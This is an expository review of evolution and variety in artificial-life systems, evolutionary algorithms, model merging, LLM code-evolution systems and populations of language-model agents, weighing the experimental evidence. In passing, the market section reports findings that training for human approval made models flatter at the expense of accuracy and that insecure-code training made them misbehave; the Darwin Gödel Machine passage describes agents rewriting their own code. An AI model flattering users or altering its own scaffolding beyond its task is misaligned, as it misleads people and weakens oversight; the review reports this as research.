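Even the successful runs give little evidence of separate niches. Every mutated copy counts as a new genotype, so anything that increases copying can raise the count. In shorter runs, raising the mutation rate from 2 to 80 per cent produced many more distinct networks but only one dominant kind of visible cell state. Jain and colleagues call the process drift rather than adaptation. Their experiment shows that regular deaths can keep lineages changing even if the new networks do nothing new.

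### Why these worlds run out of novelty

Populations can get stuck because no small change improves them. Under selection for short programs, repeated runs of Tierra ended at different minimum lengths, including 22, 27 and 30 instructions, so the populations that stopped at 27 or 30 had not found the shortest possible program. The isolated populations of Cicala and colleagues may have failed for the same reason, since bringing in code from other areas allowed progress that enlarging the population did not. Exchange between niches can therefore keep populations improving for longer, but the experimenters still have to supply the problems.

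Another explanation is that the world offers a fixed set of niches. In Avida, Chow found that doubling the length of the runs did not lastingly increase the number of types. In some environments, the number also began to level off at population sizes as small as 300. There were nine resources, and neither longer runs nor more programs could add another. Adami proposed letting one task turn its resource into another, so that programs could live off what others produce, as some of Lenski's bacteria do. The experimenter would still decide which conversions were possible.

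Evolution that appears to have stopped may only have paused. When Ray removed the advantage of being short, populations stayed near the ancestor's length for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. They then shifted to programs roughly 400 to 800 instructions long within another one or two million executed instructions. But Standish's measurements of Tierra showed that longer programs are not necessarily more complex.

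Cicala and colleagues partly attribute the limit on what their programs could solve to the 32-byte length. About 10⁷⁷ programs of that length are possible, so the population could not run out of new ones, but few complex calculations fit in 32 bytes. Still, a grid with 64 problems produced programs for polynomials of up to the sixth degree. Longer programs alone are unlikely to remove the limit, because the extra space can fill with useless code, as it did in Tierra.

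Ray argued that programs must copy themselves if evolution is to be creative, because otherwise the designer decides in advance what counts as success. Recent evidence gives this only limited support. Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the system did the copying. In that version, solutions descended from a narrower range of earlier problems, so evolved copying did open up more routes to a solution. But the version with built-in copying solved more of the harder problems, because programs could use all their space for calculation. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) compared 262,144 rules for cellular automata and found almost no correlation (−0.002) between whether a rule supported self-copying and how novel its patterns looked to an image-recognition model. Visual novelty is a crude measure, but the result gives no reason to expect that copying by itself leads to novelty.

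The most promising explanation is that organisms in these worlds have too few ways to create opportunities for each other. Pachepsky, Taylor and Jones (2002), in *Mutualism Promotes Diversity and Stability in a Simple Artificial Ecosystem*, compared simulated communities with and without the possibility of mutualism, a relationship in which both partners benefit. Many types persisted and new ones kept appearing when mutualism was possible, while one or a few types dominated from the start when it was not. They also cite Conrad and Pattee, who built one of the earliest artificial ecosystems and concluded from its limited success that such worlds needed richer interactions and more realistic environments. Cicala and colleagues similarly suspect that their programs were held back by an inability to solve problems together.

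Interaction between programs can also reduce variety. Tierra's programs exploited one another in ways Ray had not planned, but the hyper-parasites eliminated the parasites and left a nearly uniform population. Mutualism may preserve variety better because each partner depends on the other, so neither benefits for long from driving the other out.

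## Experiments with trained agents and with algorithms that protect variety

Engineers who evolve neural networks or programs usually want one good solution, but they have reason to keep several types alive during the search, because a population that settles too early on its best member loses mediocre variants that might have led to something better. Many algorithms therefore have niches built in. Some work like the limited resources in Avida, where a type's reward falls as it becomes more common. Others reserve a place for each type, so a type's survival does not show that it could last in open competition.

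### Sharing a reward

Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, distinguish two forms of fitness sharing. In explicit sharing, the researcher defines a distance between individuals, groups similar ones into species, and makes each individual share its fitness with the rest of its species. In implicit sharing, individuals that depend on the same resource share it, however different they are. For example, birds and bats are only distantly related, but they may compete for the same nesting sites.

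Suppose a population of models answers a set of training questions. With implicit sharing, the fitness of model *i* is

*F*ᵢ = Σⱼ *c*ⱼ(*s*ᵢⱼ/*z*ⱼ),

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the model's score on question *j*, *z*ⱼ is the sum of all the models' scores on that question, and *c*ⱼ is the most reward that the whole population can get from it.

In an example with three models and five questions worth one point each, models A and B both answer only the first three questions correctly, and model C answers only the last two correctly. Without sharing, A and B each score 3 and C scores 2, so C is removed first. With sharing, models that answer the same question correctly split its point, so A and B each score 1.5, while C still scores 2 and becomes the fittest. If the algorithm then copies C, the two copies score 1 each, and A and B lead again.

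Explicit sharing would give the same result here if it measured distance by the answers. If it measured distance by the weights, and A and B had very different weights, they would count as separate species. Each would keep its 3 points, and C would be last again. Abrantes and colleagues prefer implicit sharing because it protects niches rather than species, and because nobody has to decide in advance which differences between large models matter.

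### A place for each kind of behaviour

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, protects variety without dividing rewards. It is a quality-diversity algorithm, a search method that keeps the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour. The researcher chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. After placing some random solutions in the grid, the algorithm repeats four steps, which Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, set out as follows:

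1. Pick a stored solution at random.
2. Make a mutated copy of it.
3. Measure the copy's fitness and its behaviour, which determines its cell.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it is fitter than the solution already there. Otherwise, discard it.

Suppose the feature is answer length, and the grid holds a terse agent that scores 40 and a long-winded one that scores 70. A new terse agent that scores 45 replaces the old terse one, although it scores much lower than the long-winded agent. The algorithm discards a new long-winded agent that scores 65. Agents compete only within a cell, so even a useless terse agent survives until the search finds a better terse one.

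The cells stay the same throughout a run of MAP-Elites, but POET, an algorithm that Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, can create new niches as it runs. Each niche is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, paired with a neural network that learns to cross it. POET makes new courses by altering old ones and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current networks. It also checks regularly whether a network from one course would do better on another than the network already there, and if so, copies it to that course.

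POET produced courses that networks could not learn to cross by training on them directly, so training on other courses first mattered, much as exchange between areas did for the programs of Cicala and colleagues. But the designers had fixed the types of obstacle, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, so POET could combine these in new ways but could not add new types.

### Models that compete for training examples

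Abrantes and colleagues applied implicit sharing to model merging, which combines the weights of several trained networks into one. Their method, M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches), keeps an archive of models and repeatedly merges two of them. It picks a random point in the list of weights and blends the parents in one proportion before that point and in the opposite proportion after it, such as 80:20 and then 20:80. The child enters the archive if it performs better than the worst model there.

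M2N2 treats each training example as a limited resource, so a model gains most from examples that few others get right. When choosing parents, M2N2 picks the first for its shared fitness and then favours a second that does well where the first does badly, especially on examples with little competition. Abrantes and colleagues call this preference "attraction".

The first test of M2N2 used small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks started with random weights and changed by mutation as well as merging. M2N2 reached a clearly higher accuracy than the other merging methods. It was about as accurate as CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary optimiser that adjusted the weights directly, but took one hour instead of about 15. An ordinary genetic algorithm, which did not protect variety, improved faster at first when it merged networks than when it only mutated them. But merging also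 made the networks more alike, and the population soon settled on a worse solution.

MAP-Elites kept more variety than M2N2 but did worse. Its grid sorted networks by their accuracy on odd and on even digits, so it always had room for networks that were bad at both. These networks added variety but were not useful for merging. For almost every training image, M2N2's archive soon contained at least one network that classified it correctly, and the archive kept this coverage for the rest of the run.

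Abrantes and colleagues also varied the strength of competition by raising *z*ⱼ in the sharing formula to a power α. When α is 0, any number of models can earn the full reward for the same example. When α is 1, they divide it. When α is 2, two models that both get an example right receive a quarter each, so half of the reward is lost to competition. Weaker competition led to faster progress early on, but the population converged sooner and on worse networks. Shrinking the archive had a similar effect.

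A second experiment merged two language models with seven billion parameters each. One specialised in mathematics and the other in agent tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. Each method could evaluate 1,000 merged models. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Model or method | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Agent specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
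| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without the split point | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

Removing attraction lowered the average by 0.5 points, which is less than the variation between runs, so this experiment gives little reason to think that attraction helped. The split point made a difference of about 2.3 points. The 3-point gap between M2N2 without attraction and the ordinary genetic algorithm is probably the best indication of what sharing contributed. All these differences are uncertain because each method was run only three times.

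The merged model was a generalist that solved barely more than half as many mathematics problems as the specialist did. Keeping both original models and sending each task to the right one would have given an average of about 82. Merging makes sense for someone who needs a single model, but it works against niche diversification, much as random mating did in Dieckmann and Doebeli's simulations. Disagreement between the models in the archive first rose as they spread over different examples, then gradually fell as M2N2 removed weak models and combined the strengths of the rest. Sharing delayed the loss of variety for long enough to be useful, but the experiment does not show that it would have maintained specialists indefinitely.

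A third experiment merged four image generators, one trained for Japanese prompts and three mainly for English ones. M2N2 did slightly better than CMA-ES on both measures of image quality. The merged model also kept its parents' ability to follow English prompts, although Abrantes and colleagues had evolved it using only Japanese captions.

Merging works only when models are similar enough. Abrantes and colleagues suggest that populations of merging models might therefore split into species whose members can merge only with one another. They also expect pressure on models to stay compatible, because a model that can no longer merge with the rest would have no viable offspring and would stop improving. They have not tested either idea.

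### Archives in systems that rewrite code

Several recent systems use a language model to improve programs. The model receives an existing program and writes a modified version, which an automatic test then scores. The best-known system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, has found new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's store of programs draws on MAP-Elites and on island models, but Google DeepMind has not published the details. In an island model, several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members.

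OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, puts each new program on its parent's island and assigns it to a cell of that island's grid according to features such as complexity. The new program replaces the one already in the cell only if it scores higher. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system with extra rules to keep the islands different. A program can migrate only once, and an island's best program never leaves.

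In these systems, a stored program can contribute without becoming a parent. CodeEvolve shows the language model a few other programs from the archive as "inspirations" while it edits the main one, so an idea can pass between lineages even if no code does. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) leaves more of the choice to the model. Its archive records every version, including failed ones. Each island regularly receives a list of good programs from its two neighbours, and the island's agent decides whether to look at or use any of them.

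*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents and keeps them in an archive. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the code that gives it tools and a workflow. Agents rewrite their own code, and the archive keeps every new agent that can still edit a codebase, however low its score. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but each agent's chances fall as it has more children. This prevents one successful agent from producing all the offspring, but it does not reward agents for behaving differently from one another.

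After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The line of descent to the best agent on SWE-bench included two agents that scored lower than their parents, so a search that built only on improvements would have abandoned that line.

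Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with no archive, and it did worse on both tests. In that version, each new agent was a modification of the latest working one, even if that one performed poorly. The result shows that being able to return to earlier agents helps, but this does not require many different types of agent. Comparing the archive with a search that always returns to the best agent so far would have been a fairer test of variety.

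Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, applied that stricter comparison to programs that solve mathematical problems. They compared 30 search methods on twelve combinations of a language model and a problem, giving each method the same number of attempts within a combination. Their baseline always modified the best program found so far. Choosing the program to modify from a larger set of top-scoring programs produced no significant gain in any combination. This is weak evidence about variety because the top-scoring programs may be near copies of each other.

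The full OpenEvolve-style method, with a MAP-Elites grid and islands, is a better test of variety, and it came last. When Gupta and colleagues repeatedly resampled the baseline's results, the full method beat the baseline on most of the twelve combinations in only 3 per cent of the samples. They added the grid and the inspirations together, so the experiment can't show which of the two was responsible for the poor result. Dividing a limited number of attempts among several islands may also have left too few for each.

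The most successful method chose the best program as the parent four times out of five and otherwise picked one at random from everything the search had produced. It beat the baseline on most combinations in 91 per cent of the samples, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of methods tested. An archive may therefore be useful because it lets the search occasionally return to old programs, but the evidence is weak. The experiments covered only three mathematical problems and models of 3 to 120 billion parameters.

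*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested an even simpler method, which repeatedly showed a language model a random selection of earlier programs and asked for new ones. Any program that ran without errors could be selected, and scores mattered only for picking the best program at the end. At a cost of 20 dollars per problem, this method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a more elaborate evolutionary system, on six of nine mathematical problems. Asking for each program from scratch matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four.

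So at least some of the progress in these systems does not depend on selection between variants. The language model already generates sensible programs, and a large enough sample will contain some good ones. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, so the exact count is uncertain. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also objects that these simple methods do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any of the areas tested. But it proposes another simple method that it finds competitive, so it does not support elaborate archives either.

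Some direct evidence supports using archives. Assumpção and colleagues removed parts of CodeEvolve one at a time and found that the MAP-Elites archive was one of the parts important for beating AlphaEvolve's published result for packing 32 circles into a square. They attribute the result to how the parts work together rather than to any single one. An archive thus seems to help in some systems and on some problems, but nobody has shown that it helps in general.

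The archives in these systems can preserve many kinds of answer, but a person still defines the problem, and that limits which answers are possible. For one of their problems, Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the task so that programs could search a larger class of functions. All three methods then found the same better answer, and the improvement was larger than any achieved by better searching within the original task. Doebeli and Ispolatov's model has the same limitation, because the modeller chooses the number of traits.

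### Leagues and shared worlds

Variety can also arise because trained agents compete with each other. An early example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the highest rank of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Strategies in StarCraft II can beat each other in cycles, so an agent that trains only against its latest version may forget how to beat older ones. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league that kept frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents. The league also included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones.

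The league contained many strategies largely because its designers kept frozen copies of agents, which could not die out, and gave exploiters their role from the start. It shows that varied opponents can make an agent more robust, but not that so many strategies would have survived without the designers' intervention.

Neural MMO, which Joseph Suarez and colleagues introduced in the same year, comes closer to niches that nobody designed. In this simulated game world, many agents look for food and water and can fight each other. When the researchers trained several separate neural networks there, the networks' behaviour diverged, and their agents spread out into different areas to avoid competition. The researchers set the number of networks and trained all of them, so the networks did not have to outbreed each other. The networks found niches by learning, and the experiment does not show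 whether selection would have preserved them all.

### Programs that must beat their predecessors

Kumar and colleagues studied a different kind of competition in Digital Red Queen, where each new program faces the winners of earlier rounds. The setting is Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. They share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing instructions. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code, which programs in Tierra could not do. It can kill an opponent by placing a fatal instruction where the opponent is about to execute it. Some warriors scatter such instructions through memory, some make many copies of themselves, and others search for the enemy before attacking.

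In Core War, each battle has a fixed total reward, which the surviving warriors share equally at every moment. With two warriors, the total is 2. If one dies halfway through, it ends up with 0.5 and the survivor with 1.5. A warrior therefore gains by staying alive and by killing opponents early.

The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote new warriors and then mutated them. Within each round, MAP-Elites kept the best warrior for each combination of the number of parallel threads started and the amount of memory used. At the end of the round, the fittest warrior became the champion and joined the opponents for the next round.

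Kumar and colleagues first ran single rounds of evolution, each against one of 294 warriors written by people. Without any evolution, a warrior written by the language model beat an average of 1.7 per cent of the human warriors. After evolution, for 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, there was at least one evolved warrior that could beat or tie with them. But most evolved warriors had learned to deal with little besides the opponent they had trained against, and a single one beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent of the human warriors on average.

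Warriors evolved against a single opponent were specialists, but the same game and language model produced more general programs when the process ran for many rounds and the opponents kept changing. Kumar and colleagues started 96 separate runs, each from a different human-written warrior, and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that took no part in the evolution. The share that a champion could beat or tie with, which they call its generality, rose over the rounds. One of the better warriors, presented as an example, beat or tied with about 85 per cent.

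The champions of different runs also became more alike in their behaviour. Kumar and colleagues recorded each champion's results against all the human warriors, and the variation in these results between runs shrank over the rounds, although the variation in the code did not. Evolution was apparently finding different programs that did the same job, which they compare with the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

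The effect was weak. It did not appear in every run and became visible only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. If the trend continued, complete convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds. Champions also changed less from one round to the next as a run went on, but this was partly to be expected, because adding a tenth opponent makes less difference than adding a second.

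Two warriors might beat the same opponents with different tactics, so similar results do not necessarily mean similar tactics. The comparison of the code is also rough. It used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent texts. A simple statistical model predicted nearly half of the variation in generality between warriors from these numbers, so the embeddings contain information about how a program performs. Some features of the code that affect performance may therefore have converged even though the overall variation stayed the same.

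In this convergence, separate runs evolved towards the same behaviour from different starting points. It does not show one type taking over an ecosystem, because the 96 runs never interacted and a champion in one could not displace a champion in another. Within a run, old champions stayed on as opponents whether or not they could still win, and the MAP-Elites grid protected different types of warrior during each round. White and Adami's separate populations in Avida did not converge in this way.

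Kumar and colleagues also looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles of three warriors. These were common when new warriors faced only the previous champion, but their number fell by 77 per cent when new warriors faced up to ten previous champions. A warrior that must face many past opponents at once can't succeed just by exploiting the weakness of the latest one. In theory, a cycle can help keep several types in a population, so facing more past champions, which made individual warriors more robust, may also have removed a possible source of variety.

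Protecting variety within each round still helped. When Kumar and colleagues put all of a round's warriors into a single cell, so that only the fittest survived, evolution produced worse warriors, especially in later rounds. This is better evidence for MAP-Elites than most of the results on mathematical problems, possibly because tiny changes to a warrior's code can completely change the outcome of a battle. When small changes have such large effects, a search that accepts only immediate improvements easily gets stuck.

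Warriors in the grid also did well in more than one way. The best started many threads and used little memory, which makes sense because an opponent has to stop every thread to kill a warrior. Among warriors with few threads, those that spread over more of the memory did better. These two types could be separate niches, but only if they could coexist without each having its own cell in the grid.

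Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at the same time in a shared ecosystem. To find out whether the types of warrior have separate niches, an experimenter could remove the grid, let the warriors reproduce according to their success, and repeat the test Chow and colleagues used in Avida.

### Whether competition alone makes specialists

In Digital Red Queen, competition against many opponents favoured generalists. A common argument from ecology, however, is that competition alone is enough to turn identical learners into specialists. According to this argument, learners in the same niche have to divide its reward, so each would gain by moving to a less crowded niche, and they will keep moving until no two share one.

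This is true only if a learner can earn more by moving to another niche. Suppose there are four niches worth 100 each and five learners. Three learners have a niche to themselves and earn 100, while the other two share the fourth niche and earn 50 each. If one of those two moves, it has to share its new niche and still earns 50. Two learners can therefore stay in the same niche indefinitely, even though each would earn more alone. With eight learners, two to a niche, moving would lower a learner's earnings from 50 to 33.

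The argument holds when a valuable niche is empty, as when 14 agents all did the more rewarding of two tasks. So competition tends to spread learners over the niches if the empty ones are valuable enough and the learners can do the work there, but it doesn't give every learner its own niche.

The result is similar if the winner in each niche takes the whole reward instead of sharing it. Two equally good learners still get 50 each on average. If one is clearly better, the other earns almost nothing, but it gains by moving only if it can win in another niche, so a learner that is worse than its rivals at everything has no reason to move.

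Competition can have a stronger effect if only winners learn. Suppose eight identical learners compete in four kinds of task, and the winner of each round gets better at that kind of task while the losers learn nothing. A learner that is lucky early becomes more likely to win again, and its lead grows. Learners that start out identical can become permanently different this way, without any reward for being different.

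But this depends on a particular learning rule. If the losers could learn from their failures or copy the winner, its lead would shrink. The rule also does not guarantee a division of labour. If the leader in each of the four tasks were chosen independently at random from the eight learners, all four leaders would be different in only 41 per cent of cases. In every case, at least four of the eight learners would lead in no task.

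If the experimenter keeps all eight learners regardless of what they earn, those that lead in no task add to the population's apparent variety. They disappear if the experimenter instead copies successful learners over unsuccessful ones. A learner that leads in several tasks may then displace the specialists too, unless being good at one task makes it worse at another.

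## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

A new language-model agent can inherit a rewritten copy of one parent's instructions, advice from several successful agents, or texts from earlier agents that it happens to find. Researchers often call all of these processes evolution, and some use the word even when an agent only rewrites its own instructions. Whether such a population could split into lasting types depends on what new agents inherit, whether success determines which agents leave descendants, and whether a type benefits from being rare.

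### A market that removes bankrupt agents

Heredity is clearest in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, where a new agent inherits only a mutated copy of one parent's system prompt. In every round, all twenty agents in a population had to multiply the same two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The experimenters switched off the model's extended thinking, so an agent could work through the steps only by writing them out in its reply.

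Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. The other market had no fines but charged one unit per token, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer.

The founding agents were far from either target. Under fines, the average founder was right 37 per cent of the time and could expect to lose 215 units a round. Under token charges, it used 309 tokens and lost 209 units. At either rate, an agent goes bankrupt in its fifth round.

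After 25 rounds, average accuracy was 94 per cent in the market with fines and 10 per cent in the market with token charges. The prompts had changed accordingly. One late prompt from the market with fines told the agent to double-check its calculations, while one from the token market began "You are a silent calculator".

Part of the rise in accuracy may have had nothing to do with the market, because accuracy also rose in the neutral runs, where chance decided which agents disappeared and which became parents. This second rise was statistically significant before correction (*p* = 0.039), but not after correction for the twelve tests that Pilgrim and colleagues ran (*p* = 0.117). The original prompt was only two sentences long, which left rewrites plenty of room to elaborate.

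Accuracy also rose in the neutral runs, so the 57-point rise under fines cannot all be credited to selection. In the final rounds, which give a fairer comparison, accuracy was significantly higher under fines than in the neutral runs and significantly lower under token charges, so selection affected accuracy in both markets. Token use also ended significantly lower under token charges than in the neutral runs, but its rise under fines could be due to mutation and chance. The neutral runs replaced more than twice as many agents as the market with fines, which gave mutations more time to accumulate, so mutation alone may have raised accuracy less under fines than it did in the neutral runs.

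### Accuracy and cost as correlated traits

The token market rewarded right and wrong answers equally, but accuracy still collapsed because it was correlated with token use. Correlated traits change together because they share a mechanism. An agent that writes out the steps of a long multiplication, for example, uses more tokens and is more likely to get the right answer. The market removed agents that wrote a lot, and these were mostly the ones that wrote out their working.

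Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the neutral runs (0.78), so selection did not create it. The outcome resembles the selfishness that some authors expect selection to produce, but no agent chose to give up accuracy for its own profit, because neither the agents nor the model that rewrote their prompts knew how the market paid.

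The correlation depends on the model and the task. An agent with a calculator could be both brief and right, and customers who checked the answers would stop paying for wrong ones. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that customers in some real markets cannot or do not check. They also mention less predictable links between traits. For example, other researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways, and that training for human approval encouraged flattery at the expense of accuracy. These effects came from training rather than from selection between agents, but if such traits also vary together among agents, selecting for one would also increase the other.

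### Two markets with one niche each

| Average over ten runs | Fines for errors | Charge per token | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per run | about 19 | about 49 | 48 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

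The populations in the two markets became very different, but each lost most of its founding lineages. Turnover alone does not explain the loss. The token market and the neutral runs replaced almost the same number of agents, but far fewer lineages survived in the token market. The market with fines also ended with fewer lineages than the neutral runs, although it replaced fewer than half as many agents.

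Selection probably lasted longer in the token market. By the end, the average agent under fines was making a profit of about 70 units a round, so bankruptcies should have become rare. The average agent under token charges was still losing 60 units a round, so there was pressure to become terser.

Neither market gave agents an advantage for being rare. An agent's income depended only on its own answers, however many others answered the same way, so each market offered a single niche. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. They suggest testing markets that put a price on both accuracy and tokens, but a single combined price would only change which compromise between the two is best.

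A test for niches would need two groups of customers with limited budgets, one paying for correct answers and the other for short ones. The experimenter could then make each type of agent rare in turn, as Chow and colleagues did in Avida, and see whether its numbers recovered.

### Cooperation passed on as advice

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent's success did depend on the other agents. The agents played the Donor Game, in which one agent in each pair can give part of its wealth to the other, who receives twice that amount. Everyone gets rich if everyone gives, but in the short run each agent does better by keeping what it has. No two agents met twice in a game, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Donors saw how much the recipient had given the last time it was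 a donor, how much the recipient of that donation had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back.

Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations for each of three models. Each population had twelve agents running on the same model. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing strategies of their own. They repeated this for ten generations.

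Average wealth grew strongly in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. Runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and in several of them wealth rose before collapsing. These models date from 2024, so the differences between them are weak evidence about current models.

The three Claude runs in which cooperation succeeded began with average donations of 50, 53 and 54 per cent, and the two in which it failed began with 44 and 47. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails if it starts below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one. If there is a threshold, the starting mix would decide which type takes over, and this kind of frequency dependence reduces variety.

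In a second version, donors could also pay some of their own wealth to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. This option helped the Claude populations but made the Gemini ones much poorer, because Gemini agents used it in about 14 per cent of encounters.

Vallinder and Hughes's experiment had both heredity and selection, but it is hard to tell how much selection contributed. The prompt stated that the best half of the agents would survive, so newcomers could work out a better strategy instead of just inheriting one. Newcomers also tended to be more generous than the survivors in Claude populations and less generous in GPT-4o populations, which suggests a bias in how the models rewrote strategies. The experiment had no neutral condition to measure this bias. In the best Claude run, selection favoured the more generous agents in six of the ten generations, hardly more than expected by chance.

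The way strategies were inherited also made lasting types less likely, because each newcomer read the advice of all six survivors and could blend it, so different strategies could easily merge. In principle, a population of generous agents offers a niche to a free rider, which gains as long as it is rare. Vallinder and Hughes measured the level of cooperation but did not test whether a minority of free riders could persist.

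### A world in which agents leave texts behind

*TerraLingua* describes a simulated world in which agents can inherit traits from a parent and ideas from texts that strangers wrote. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each with 50 units of energy and at most 100 steps to live. They lose one unit at every step, regain energy by eating and die when it runs out. They can also send messages, give energy to their neighbours or steal it from them, and reproduce without a mate, which uses 50 units. All the agents run on the same open-weight language model.

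Each agent's prompt lists its eight numerical traits, including honesty, dominance, openness and desire to reproduce. An agent's offspring inherit a mutated copy of these numbers. Agents can also write short texts, called artifacts, and leave them on the grid, where others can read, edit, carry off or destroy them. An artifact can outlive its author, which makes writing one a form of niche construction.

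The experiment compared eight conditions, each with five runs of up to 3,000 steps. In the standard condition, food was scarce, agents saw only a short history, and the prompt included a statement that they had no set goal and could choose their own. Six other conditions each made one change: removing the traits, removing the passage about goals, encouraging creativity, deducting energy for writing artifacts, letting agents see the last 20 steps, or making existing artifacts invisible. The eighth condition combined plentiful food with the 20-step history. The table shows how long populations lasted and how much they wrote in six of the eight conditions.

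| Condition | Average duration (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Invisible artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| No passage about goals | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| 20-step history | 755 | 2.8 |
| 20-step history and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |

Agents encouraged to be creative wrote a great deal but neglected food and reproduction. Their populations died out after little more than one lifetime, so they had almost no time to evolve. Plentiful food did not help populations last either. Among populations whose agents saw a 20-step history, those with scarce food lasted longer.

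In the standard condition, a family that survived for 1,671 steps must have included at least 17 agents in succession, which leaves time for selection to act on the inherited traits. Selection is likely, because agents need energy to survive and reproduce. All agents ate the same food, and *TerraLingua* does not report whether any trait became more common or whether agents with different traits obtained energy in different ways.

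The texts did not seem to depend on inherited traits. Populations without inherited traits produced texts that were, on average, as complex as those of the standard populations, on a scale that combines vocabulary, sentence structure and predictability. The best evidence of change over generations therefore concerns the texts rather than the agents.

### Roles and lineages of texts

*TerraLingua* used an algorithm to group agents that had interacted a lot, then used a language model to label the behaviour in each group's records from a fixed list. The list included division of labour, defined as stable, complementary roles. Division of labour was lowest where artifacts were invisible, with a score of 0.213 after adjustment for group size. In other conditions, agents used artifacts to assign roles. One guide suggested that agents with high openness should explore unknown areas and that conscientious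 ones should plan routes.

Such roles are not necessarily niches, because an agent can take on a role that a text suggests and later drop it, and its offspring may do something else. The guide, however, linked roles to inherited traits. If agents followed it, children would tend to do the same work as their parents, and explorers might be most valuable when there were few of them. To test this, the researchers would have to follow families and measure how reproduction changed as each role became more common.

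The artifacts also formed lineages, which the study traced by using a language model to judge which earlier artifacts each new one's author had drawn on. Only links in which the model had high confidence were kept. The longest line of descent averaged 175 artifacts in the standard condition, 200 with a 20-step history and 51 when agents could not see artifacts. Lineages in this last condition were probably short because agents had no access to earlier texts. Lack of time does not explain the difference, since these populations lasted longest.

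Even so, 51 is a surprisingly long line of descent for texts that nobody could read. Agents could still pass on ideas in messages or remember what they had written themselves. The language model may also have wrongly labelled similar texts as descendants of one another, in which case some of the links in the other conditions are false too.

*TerraLingua* concludes that the standard condition best supported cumulative culture, partly because its lineages were much longer than those of populations with plentiful food, which had an average length of 102. But the standard populations also lasted about four times as long, and lineages grew more than twice as fast where food was plentiful. The standard condition therefore produced longer lineages because its populations survived longer, rather than because culture accumulated faster.

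A few artifacts had many descendants while most had few. Agents may have selected the most useful ones, but random copying would also give a few texts many more descendants than the rest. A control in which agents copied texts at random, like the neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues, would show how much of the pattern is due to selection.

On a scale from 0 to 5, about 0.4 per cent of the texts in the standard condition scored above 3 for novelty, compared with about 1.6 per cent where food was plentiful. Each text's score depended on what came before it, so early texts had an advantage. One that read just "Hello, I'm alive!" received a 5 because it appeared at the start. Short runs contain a larger proportion of early texts, which may account for some of the difference between the conditions.

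*TerraLingua* relates its design to Soros and Stanley's conditions for open-ended evolution. Its agents kept building on earlier work, producing long lineages, but the runs lasted at most 3,000 steps and so cannot show that this would continue indefinitely.

### A language model as the observer

Much of this evidence depends on how well two Claude models interpreted the records. The procedure in *TerraLingua* required the model to quote the passage that supported each behaviour it marked, and a second pass checked its work. The novelty scores were averages of five attempts, which reduces random error but not a bias that all five share. The paper mentions a comparison with human assessments but gives no rate of agreement.

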